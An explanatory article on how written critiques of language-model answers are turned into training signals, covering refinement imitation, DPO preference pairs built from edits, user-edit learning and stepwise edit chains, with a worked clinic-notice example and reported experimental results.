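# Turning written critiques into preference pairs, unlikelihood targets and reward signals

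## What does a written critique say that a score does not, and how can training use it?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text. In the next stage, called post-training, they use feedback to adjust the model so that its answers suit the people who use it. Most of that feedback has been ratings or judgments that one answer is better than another. But people can also correct a model in words, as they correct each other. A critique is a written comment on what is right or wrong with a model's answer.

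Training algorithms change a model by lowering a number (the loss) or raising one (the reward), so they cannot use a written critique directly. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, rates critiques as more expressive than plain scores but adds that some learning algorithms can use them only after further processing. That processing always requires choosing which parts of the critique to keep.

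### A notice, a summary and a complaint

Suppose a clinic posts this notice: "The clinic will close at 3 pm on Friday for repairs. For urgent needs, call the on-call nurse." A model summarizes it as "The clinic will close at 3 pm on Thursday for repairs." A reader comments: "The day is wrong, and you left out the nurse, which matters most to patients."

This summary might score 3 out of 10. The comment contains at least five separate pieces of information, and a score obscures or omits nearly all of them.

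A written critique says what is wrong, which a score does not. The clinic critique points out one false statement, the wrong day, and one omission, the nurse. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to criticize model-written summaries of Reddit posts, and offered them coverage, accuracy and coherence as headings for the fault. The wrong day would be a fault of accuracy and the missing nurse one of coverage. Their annotators had to name only the most important shortcoming, so under that rule the clinic critique would have left out one of its two faults.

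A written critique shows, in part, where the fault lies. "The day" refers to one word in the answer, "Thursday", but the complaint about the nurse concerns an omission, so the answer has no words to mark. Any method that works by highlighting bad words will have trouble with half of this critique, the half the reader cared about more.

A written critique shows how serious the critic thinks each fault is. The critic who wrote that the omission "matters most to patients" ranked it above the wrong day, and a total of 3 out of 10 doesn't show that ranking. Another reader might rank the faults differently, because a patient who turns up on Friday at four would find a locked door.

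The critique gives some indication of what would be better. The reader wants the nurse mentioned but never writes "Friday," so whoever fixes the summary has to get the day from the notice. A refinement is a new version that a person or model writes to address a critique. Here, one refinement would be "The clinic will close at 3 pm on Friday for repairs; for urgent needs, call the on-call nurse."

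Last, the critique hints at its scope, meaning the other prompts where the same advice holds. The words "to patients" suggest that summaries of other patient notices should also tell people whom to call, but a summary of a quarterly budget doesn't need to mention an on-call nurse. A human assistant would work this out without being told, but a training procedure has no such common sense. Applying feedback to prompts outside its scope is called overgeneralization.

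### How much more is in the words?

Researchers often describe the difference between a critique and a score in bits. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, and *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a robotics paper, uses this limit to argue for comments over pairwise choices. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, similarly argue that for language models a reward or preference label gives about one bit per answer, while text can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix. Ranking more than two answers helps somewhat, but *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that rankings still leave out how strongly people prefer one answer and why.

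Papers often claim that a written critique conveys more than a score, but fewer measure the difference. *LILO* (2025) measures it in Bayesian optimization, a way of searching for good settings with few trials, and finds that a single plain-language statement could do better than as many as 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. *LILO* cautions that the effort of writing a message is hard to equate with the effort of making a comparison. Searching over settings is also quite different from training a language model, so the result shows that the gap can be large but is weak evidence of its size elsewhere.

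The one-bit argument also counts only the information in the label. If the two answers are the faulty clinic summary and its refinement, and 99 readers in 100 would pick the refinement, the label carries only about 0.08 bits. Nearly all of what a model can learn from the pair is in the difference between the two texts. This is why converting a critique into a preference pair can preserve part of its content, even though the conversion discards every word the critic wrote.

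### Token probabilities and likelihood training

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The clinic will close at 3 pm on", a model might give 0.55 to "Thursday", 0.35 to "Friday" and 0.10 to everything else (the numbers are invented). The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

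$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

$\pi$ stands for the model, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. These logarithms are zero or negative, so a longer answer usually has a lower total.

Likelihood training raises the probability of every token in a target text by minimizing the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. If the target contains "Friday" where the model gives it probability 0.35, that token contributes $-\log 0.35 \approx 1.05$ to the loss. After training raises the probability to 0.70, the token contributes 0.36. Fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training on bulk text, but with different data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

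Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of "Friday" lowers the probability of other tokens. The loss does not specify which ones, and it does not mark "Thursday" as a mistake. It also does not distinguish the tokens that answer the critique from the rest. Tokens that already have a probability near one add almost nothing to the loss, but an unusual phrase in the refinement changes the model just as "Friday" does.

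### The baseline: imitate the refinement

The easiest way to use a critique is to put it in the prompt and let the model try again. That fixes one answer but does not change the model. Training the model on such two-step exchanges does not solve the problem either, because users mostly want a good first answer. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) over both attempts improved the second answer but did little for the first.

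So the standard recipe trains a model to produce the refinement from the original prompt. In the version by Scheurer and colleagues, a model reads a Reddit post, a first summary and a person's critique, and writes five refinements. A second prompt is used to check whether each refinement incorporates the feedback, and the best one is kept. Likelihood training then teaches OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 2020) to produce that refinement from the post alone, so the critique does not enter the final loss.

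Crowd workers judged that 57.4% of the refinements chosen in this way addressed the critique's most important point. When the model rewrote its summary without seeing any critique, 30.8% did so, by luck or general improvement. The critique helped, but many refinements still missed its main point. These models are now several generations old, and current ones should follow instructions far better. The next step, from refinement to likelihood, also loses content, and that loss does not depend on the model's skill.

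The gains from imitation were modest. With 5,000 examples, the trained model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, against 28.9% for a model trained on human summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gap is small relative to the uncertainty. The quality of the critiques also seems to matter. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues reported roughly human-level summaries from 100 critiques they wrote themselves. With 100 critiques from varied crowd workers, the model trained in the 2023 study did worse than the instruction-tuned model that had written the first summaries.

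In later work, Song and colleagues point to a further weakness of imitation, which is that the model learns nothing from wrong refinements. They treat imitation as a special case of a broader rule that weights each refinement by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. A refinement that does worse than that average gets a negative weight, so training lowers its probability. Plain imitation gives correct refinements a weight of one and wrong ones a weight of zero. In their experiments, it did worse than the variants that subtract the average.

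### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, the better one labelled chosen and the worse one rejected. The classic use of such pairs is to train a reward model, which scores answers as people would. It is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, instead of token probabilities.

People supply choices and the reward model needs scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two. It sets the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

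$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people in fact made, so the loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

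Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. A single preference pair also doesn't record how strong the preference was, as Lambert points out. A summary that sends patients to a clinic on a day it is closed and a summary with a clumsy comma are both recorded as "rejected". The fitted scores can recover some of the strength if people disagree more often about commas than about closing days, but that takes many similar pairs.

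Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

### The DPO loss, term by term

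Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that best balances reward against drift is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It is the reference model with good answers scaled up and bad ones scaled down; $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over all possible answers. But it depends on the prompt alone, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, and so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for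 the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The first fraction measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, scaled by $\beta$, serves as the reward gap. Comparing each answer with its own starting probability keeps a long refinement from scoring lower merely because it is long.

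In an invented example for the clinic, the reference model gives the refinement a log-probability of −20 and the original summary −12. After some training, these become −18 and −14. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is $0.1 \times (2 - (-2)) = 0.4$, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. Each gradient step pushes the refinement's log-probability up and the original's down, with a weight that shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.4 now. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could severely degrade the model. The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities had gone to −21 and −17, although the better summary would then be less likely than before. This is known as likelihood displacement.

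DPO also recovers some of the critique's information about where the faults are. Both clinic summaries open with the same words up to "on", so the terms for those tokens cancel, and the first contrast is between "Friday" and "Thursday". The refinement mentions the nurse, whom the original left out. But the preference pair doesn't preserve the critic's ranking of the two faults or any indication of scope.

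The original 2023 tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment, summarization and dialogue. Lambert still considers the method widely used.

### Five other conversions

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much they compress feedback, from giving the model the whole critique during training to using a single number per comparison. But a model trained to act on full critiques may learn to obey wrong ones. Many methods compromise between using the full text and imitation, the baseline for judging the alternatives, and five of these compromises matter most.

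- A preference pair sets the original summary, as rejected, against the refinement, as chosen, and so contrasts what the model writes without the critique and with it.
- An unlikelihood target is a text or token that the critic condemned, such as "Thursday", and training lowers its probability directly.
- A dense reward gives separate numbers to parts of an answer, so that a marked stretch (a span) like "on Thursday" costs points while the correct hour does not.
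- A reward model trained on the text learns from the critic's reasons as well as the verdict, and a generative reward model writes a critique of its own before it gives a verdict.
- Synthetic pairs start from one general remark, such as "always tell patients whom to call", for which a model invents many prompts with a better and a worse answer to each.

The main difficulty with synthetic pairs is deciding which invented prompts the critique covers. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, cites earlier work that builds such pairs while limiting how much the model changes in unrelated contexts.

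## How does a critique become a preference pair?

A developer samples an answer from the model, collects a critique of it, and has a person or a model write a refinement. After checking that the refinement is better than the first answer, the developer stores both under the original prompt, with the refinement labelled chosen and the first answer labelled rejected. The critique guides the refinement and the check, but the training data don't include it.

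### Where the two answers come from

The first three steps, answering, critiquing and revising, were in use before the original answer and its revision were treated as a preference pair. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes its own answers against written principles and then revises them. *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023), which compares ways to train on critiques, classes these revisions under imitation, which ignores the answer that the revision replaced. Constitutional AI also used preference pairs, but made them by sampling two answers and having a model pick the better one.

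Xu and colleagues credit the practice of pairing an improved answer with the original to Yu, Lin and colleagues' *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback* (2023). Yu and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in place of human annotators. GPT-3.5 suggested improvements to an answer, Vicuna rewrote the answer to follow them, and the rewritten and original answers formed a pair for training a reward model or for DPO. GPT-4 rated the trained models from 1 to 5. DPO on these pairs alone raised the average from 3.49 to 3.77. Scores rose from 3.81 to 4.43 on question answering and from 3.72 to 4.24 on dialogue, but fell from 2.94 to 2.65 on summarization. Training on a mixture of critiques, direct rewrites and plain choices between two answers reached an average of 4.37.

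Later pipelines differ mainly in who writes the refinement. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, used one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to write both answers in the pair. The model answers a prompt, receives its answer back with one sentence of feedback, explains in two or three sentences what to change, and then rewrites the answer. It is instructed to keep everything important from the original. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, revise answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4-turbo received the same instruction for every answer, to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, instead of a critique of each one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that Meta used human revisions in developing Llama 3.1.

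These pipelines all use the model's own answer as the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that if a model usually writes answers that would score 9 out of 10, training it to prefer an 8 over a 6 may make it worse. In UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, a model weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers. Pairing the model's own answer with a refinement that improves on it avoids this problem.

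The check should establish whether the refinement improves on the original response, but some pipelines skip it, and Yu and colleagues don't describe one. Many of the refinements that Scheurer and colleagues selected missed the critique's main point, so a pipeline that labels every refinement "chosen" may mislabel many pairs. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) points out that a checker can use the critique to ask whether the refinement fixed what the critic complained about. That test isn't enough, because a summary that now includes Friday and the nurse but wrongly changes the closing time to 2 pm would pass it.

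Improving the refinement seems to help more than working on the rejected answer. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that performance changed little when they held the chosen answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones. It rose consistently when they held the rejected answers fixed and improved the chosen ones.

### The reward hidden in the pairs

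The original model $\pi^-$ and the refiner $\pi^+$ are both policies, meaning probability distributions over answers to a prompt. Stephan and colleagues worked out what DPO learns when every rejected answer comes from $\pi^-$ and every chosen answer from $\pi^+$.

Suppose the two answers, $y$ and $y'$, arrive shuffled. Either $y$ is the refinement and $y'$ the original, or the other way round. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y$ is the refinement is

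$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)\,\pi^-(y' \mid x)}{\pi^+(y \mid x)\,\pi^-(y' \mid x) + \pi^+(y' \mid x)\,\pi^-(y \mid x)}.$$

Since the pipeline always labels the refinement as chosen, this is also the probability that $y$ wins the comparison. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the products into a difference:

$$\log \frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = \log \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^+(y' \mid x)}{\pi^-(y' \mid x)}.$$

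This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)},$$

up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. An answer earns a high reward if the refiner writes it much more often than the original model does. Human judgment enters only through the refiner's habits, and nothing in the formula measures quality.

Put into the formula for the best policy from the DPO derivation, with the original model as the reference, this reward gives

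$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^-(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the clinic notice has three possible summaries: the faulty one, a corrected one, and a corrected one that ends with an apology for the inconvenience. The original model writes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the refiner with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The refiner is one seventh as likely as the original model to write the faulty summary, and three times as likely to write each of the others. At $\beta = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the three weights are $0.7 \times (1/7)^2 = 0.014$, $0.2 \times 3^2 = 1.8$ and $0.1 \times 3^2 = 0.9$. The last column shows each weight divided by their sum, 2.714.

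| Summary | Original model | Refiner | Reward | Optimum, β = 2 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 | 0.337 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Corrected | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.442 | 0.6 | 0.663 |
| Corrected, with apology | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.221 | 0.3 | 0.332 |

At $\beta = 2$ the optimum is the rescaled geometric mean of the two policies. At $\beta = 1$ the original model's probabilities cancel and the optimum is the refiner itself. Likelihood training on the refinements has the same optimum, because a model that perfectly imitates samples from $\pi^+$ ends up as $\pi^+$. In this idealized case, the rejected answers therefore give DPO no advantage over imitation at $\beta = 1$. Below 1, DPO moves further from the original model than the refiner does, and it nearly eliminates the faulty summary, which the refiner still produced one time in ten.

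Pan and colleagues reach the same formula for any pair of chosen and rejected distributions, without assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also analyse a simplified version of DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the model generates new rejected ones throughout training. This too reduces to imitating the chosen answers.

In practice, $\beta$ is usually well below 1. Stephan and colleagues trained at 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. They found that 0.05 made the model follow the feedback less and overgeneralize it more, while values above 0.1 only made it follow the feedback less. The formula alone doesn't predict the result at 0.05. It describes the end point of perfect training on unlimited data, and they trained for a single pass over a small dataset.

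Xu and colleagues compared imitation with DPO on the same kind of refinements, using 1,317 critiques and two 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models from 2023. Training on preference pairs with DPO gave a small advantage over imitation, and only when the model writing the refinements was already competent. GPT-4 judged the models' responses against those of an older OpenAI model. The chat-tuned Llama won 81.1% of comparisons before training, 79.3% after imitation and 83.2% after DPO. The untuned Llama won 1.9% before training, 4.0% after imitation and 3.1% after DPO. Xu and colleagues suspect that this weaker model wrote poor refinements for itself. A method that penalizes individual tokens beat both imitation and DPO on these tests.

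### An edit is not an independent draw

The derivation multiplies $\pi^+(y)$ by $\pi^-(y')$, which is correct only if the refinement doesn't depend on the original answer. Pan and colleagues make the same assumption "for simplicity". But a refinement responds to a particular answer, and Stephan and colleagues include that answer in the refiner's prompt.

Suppose the refiner leaves both good summaries as they are. Given the faulty one, it writes the corrected summary in four cases out of seven and the version with the apology in two. In the remaining case it misses the fault and returns the same text. Its overall output is 0.1 faulty, 0.6 corrected and 0.3 corrected with an apology, as in the table, but the pairs are very different from independent draws. Four in ten have the same text on both sides, so their loss is 0.69 whatever the model does, and the model learns nothing from them. In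 the other six, the faulty summary is always the rejected answer.

When one summary always wins a comparison, no finite reward gap fits the data. The DPO optimum therefore gives the faulty summary zero probability at every $\beta$, whereas the formula for independent draws gave it 0.1 at $\beta = 1$. The data never compare the two good summaries, so they don't determine how the model should divide its probability between them. Imitation doesn't depend on the pairing, so it still gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. DPO and imitation are therefore not equivalent at $\beta = 1$ for real edits, and in this example DPO does better.

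### A user's edit, read three ways

The best-developed analysis of dependent pairs comes from a setting where nobody writes a critique at all. Someone asks a writing assistant for an email, changes the draft and sends it. The changed draft is a refinement, and the user's complaint stays unspoken. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, observe that one such edit can serve as three kinds of training data:

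- The edited text is a supervised target, for likelihood training.
- The edited text and the draft form a preference pair, for DPO.
- The amount of editing is a cost. Misra and colleagues count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text, and reinforcement learning can then train the model to produce drafts that need fewer.

Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who receives draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. The pair $(y, y')$ can arise in two ways: the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. For the resulting preferences to follow Bradley-Terry, Misra and colleagues assume what they call the balance equation:

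$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\star$ is the ideal policy, the one that best trades off low editing cost against drift from the reference model. The equation requires that users turn worse drafts into better ones more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much more likely the better draft is under the ideal policy. Putting it into Bayes' rule gives a reward of $\log(\pi_\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which has the same form as before with the ideal policy in the refiner's place. (The printed derivation drops a factor of $1/\beta$ here, so DPO's optimum matches $\pi_\star$ exactly only at $\beta = 1$.)

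This explains why DPO and imitation give different results on edits. Misra and colleagues prove that repeated editing would converge to $\pi_\star$, and that if the model already wrote drafts according to $\pi_\star$, editing would leave the distribution unchanged. Imitation learns the result of only one round of edits. They also show that if a user turns any draft into the best possible answer with probability at least $\gamma$, each round multiplies the distance to $\pi_\star$ by at most $1 - \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.3$, up to 70% of the distance may remain after one round, and therefore after imitation.

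Their theorems on training follow the same pattern. Imitation has an error that shrinks with more data, plus a fixed error that is large when the model starts far from the ideal and users fix only a little at a time. DPO has no such fixed error, but it needs more examples the less well the edited pairs cover the answers that other policies would give. Learning from the cost works best when a simple function can predict the cost and the original model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Their version uses a deliberately pessimistic cost estimate that can't be computed efficiently in general, so they prove a bound but don't run it.

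The balance equation relies on a strong assumption about people. Deleting a sentence takes a second, while writing a missing one takes thought and perhaps another look at the source. A user who cuts padding but rarely adds what the draft left out would therefore appear to prefer short drafts. For the clinic summary, this would teach the model to favor brevity even though the worse fault was an omission.

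In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. The user had hidden preferences, such as "second person narrative" or "brief", that depended on the kind of article. A "strong" user edited every draft to meet all of them, while a "weak" user edited each draft to meet only a few. Misra and colleagues trained on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from each kind of user and always tested with a strong one. The table gives the average amount of editing at test time relative to draft length, so lower is better.

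| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edit pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did worse when it learned from weak users, as the theory predicts. On summaries it went from 0.54 with strong users to 0.93 with weak ones, hardly better than no training, although results varied a lot between runs. DPO did better than imitation on weak users' edits in both tasks. With strong users, it did better than imitation on emails but much worse on summaries, where it did worse than the untrained model. The theory doesn't explain that failure, but repetitive outputs may. DPO models and models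 trained on both losses tended to repeat the same text until they hit the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetition from every method's output before scoring.

Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries, plausibly because the imitation term directly raises the probability of the edited text, while DPO can fit its pairs even as that probability falls (likelihood displacement). On emails, the combination was no better than DPO with strong users and clearly worse with weak ones. The method in the last row trains all three models and uses a simple trial-and-error rule to choose among them during use, based on how much users edit. Across the four settings, it trailed the best method by at most 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the added losses. That difference is within the run-to-run spread, but with the rule, the developer doesn't have to know in advance which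 loss suits the users. The ranking was similar when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time. No human users took part, and the simulated ones have fixed preferences and unlimited patience, so the results are better evidence of the methods' relative weaknesses than of how they would perform on real deployment logs.

### Lost reasons and stray changes

A preference pair contains the correction without the reason for it. The clinic pair favours "Friday" over "Thursday" but doesn't record that the day should match the notice. A model could fit this pair by learning to copy the day from the notice or by learning that clinics close on Fridays. It would need many pairs with different notices and different days to tell the two lessons apart, whereas a reader who has the notice can do so from the comment "the day is wrong".

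The preference pair also loses the severity of each error. Misra and colleagues' edit cost gives each revision a size, but it measures typing, not severity. Correcting the day changes one word, adding the nurse adds seven, and thoroughly polishing the style would have a higher edit cost than either.

The pair also includes changes that no critic asked for, and these count as evidence too, because every difference between the two texts does. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call these changes spurious. In one of their examples, Llama had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table as two, and GPT-4-turbo corrected the number to three. The revision also dropped the closing question to the user and added a remark on Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". DPO rewards all three changes alike. Their pipeline aims at minimal revision, yet the chosen and rejected answers had on average only about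 43% of their distinct tokens in common.

A low $\beta$ can magnify a refiner's habits. In the table of three summaries, the refiner wrote the corrected summary twice as often as the version with the apology, just as the original model did, so the apology earned no extra reward. If a slightly more polite refiner wrote each version with probability 0.45, the optimum for independent draws would give the version with the apology a probability of 0.45 at $\beta = 1$, 0.66 at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$, the value Stephan and colleagues used. Actual training stops well short of this optimum but moves in that direction, even though no critique asked for an apology.

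Some stray changes do damage because they break something that the original got right. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes this problem for prompts with several constraints. If the chosen answer meets constraints A, B, C and D while the rejected one meets D, E and F, the pair may teach the model that E and F are undesirable. The paper proposes reversing each constraint in the prompt that the chosen answer breaks, so that the chosen answer satisfies the whole prompt. For example, a request for fewer than 200 words becomes a request for at least 200. This works for written constraints that can be checked. It can't help with an apology or a change of tone, which no constraint mentions, so for those the developer has to keep the two texts closer together.

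## Do several small edits teach more than one full rewrite?

One way to keep the two texts in a preference pair close is to fix one fault at a time and store every version. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) does this with feedback from people. Annotators highlighted the passages they disliked in a model's answer and gave their reasons. The same model then revised the answer one highlighted passage at a time, so an answer with five disliked passages produced a chain of six versions. Each two neighbouring versions became a preference pair, with the later one chosen and the earlier one rejected.

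### The clinic critique in two steps

The clinic critique names two faults, so it yields a chain of three versions:

1. "The clinic will close at 3 pm on Thursday for repairs."
2. "The clinic will close at 3 pm on Friday for repairs."
3. "The clinic will close at 3 pm on Friday for repairs; for urgent needs, call the on-call nurse."

A full rewrite sets version 3 against version 1. The chain sets version 2 against version 1, and version 3 against version 2.

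Let $g_1$ be how much higher DPO's implicit reward is for version 2 than for version 1, and $g_2$ how much higher it is for version 3 than for version 2. The loss on the full pair, version 3 against version 1, depends only on $g_1 + g_2$. A model with $g_1 = 0$ and $g_2 = 2$ has learned to mention the nurse but has learned nothing about the day. Its loss on the full pair is 0.13, the same as for a model with $g_1 = g_2 = 1$. On the chain, the two losses add up to 0.82 for the first model and 0.63 for the second, so the chain favours fixing both faults.

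The benefit takes time to appear, though. One pair in the chain pushes version 2 up and the other pushes it down. At the start of DPO training the two pushes have equal weight and cancel, so the first update is identical to the one from the full pair. The updates differ only once the model's preference for the better version has grown faster in one pair than in the other.

The omission is still awkward to highlight because an annotator would have to mark the whole sentence and call it incomplete. Each fault gets one pair, so the chain doesn't record that the reader cared more about the nurse.

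### From highlights to 1,303 pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues wanted long answers in which readers would object to different parts. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice. In a pilot, three annotators explained their highlights in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "It's too wordy." Before training, four new annotators mostly ticked reasons from this list instead of writing their own.

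The new annotators marked 145 liked and 1,303 disliked passages in 277 answers, an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. They gave an average of 3.8 reasons per passage. The highlights total about 115,000 words, or roughly 80 per passage, so a single edit often covered several sentences.

Llama received the source document, its own answer and all of one annotator's feedback, and wrote the whole chain of edits. It could adjust neighbouring text to keep the answer coherent. If an edit-distance check found that a step changed several places, Llama regenerated the chain. No check tested whether each step improved the answer. CH-Wang and colleagues say the edits run from left to right, but the prompt they print orders them by the highlights' ID numbers, which they had randomized.

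Annotating two answers took 455 seconds on average, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for only choosing the better one. The extra time was probably small because annotators had to read a hard question and two long answers either way. CH-Wang and colleagues count 10.4 potential pairs per session (the choice itself plus 4.7 edits on each answer) and estimate that the method is more than nine times faster per pair, though they warn that not all pairs may be equally useful. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) also found little difference in time, with workers taking about six minutes per question whether they marked the faults in one answer or compared four answers in pairs.

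When all the annotators worked on the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement on exact passages and reasons, which mattered most for the edits, was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that annotators left out faults that others marked and would have endorsed those marks if asked. This is plausible, but the annotators were not asked. In the 2023 study, workers agreed more on marked faults than on pairwise choices, but they had only three broad categories of fault to choose from.

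### Seven models

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways and compared the results with the original model. Elo scores summarize the results of head-to-head comparisons. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, and 169 points about 73%. Each interval in the table is the 95% range for a model's Elo gap from the best model.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Distance from best | Elo, GPT-4 as judge | Distance from best |
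|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 0 | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Ordinary A/B pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Stepwise edits, random subset | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
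| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | best | 1629 | best |

Stepwise edits did better than full rewrites, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Based on human judgments, the interval for the stepwise model's win rate against the full-rewrite model runs from 43% to 71%. The judges made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, or about 12 for each pairing of the seven models. GPT-4 judged every pairing on 138 prompts, and its interval is narrower, from 46% to 58%. Any advantage of stepwise edits is therefore probably small, at least for this model and these answers.

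The extra pairs added little too. Cutting the stepwise data from 1,303 pairs to 277 lowered the score by 14 points with human judges and 27 with GPT-4, both well within the uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar when small models wrote sonnets. Training on 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts brought no gain over imitation, while 97 pairs built from more prompts brought a tiny gain. All of the paper's differences are small, so this is only weak evidence for measuring a dataset by its prompts rather than its pairs.

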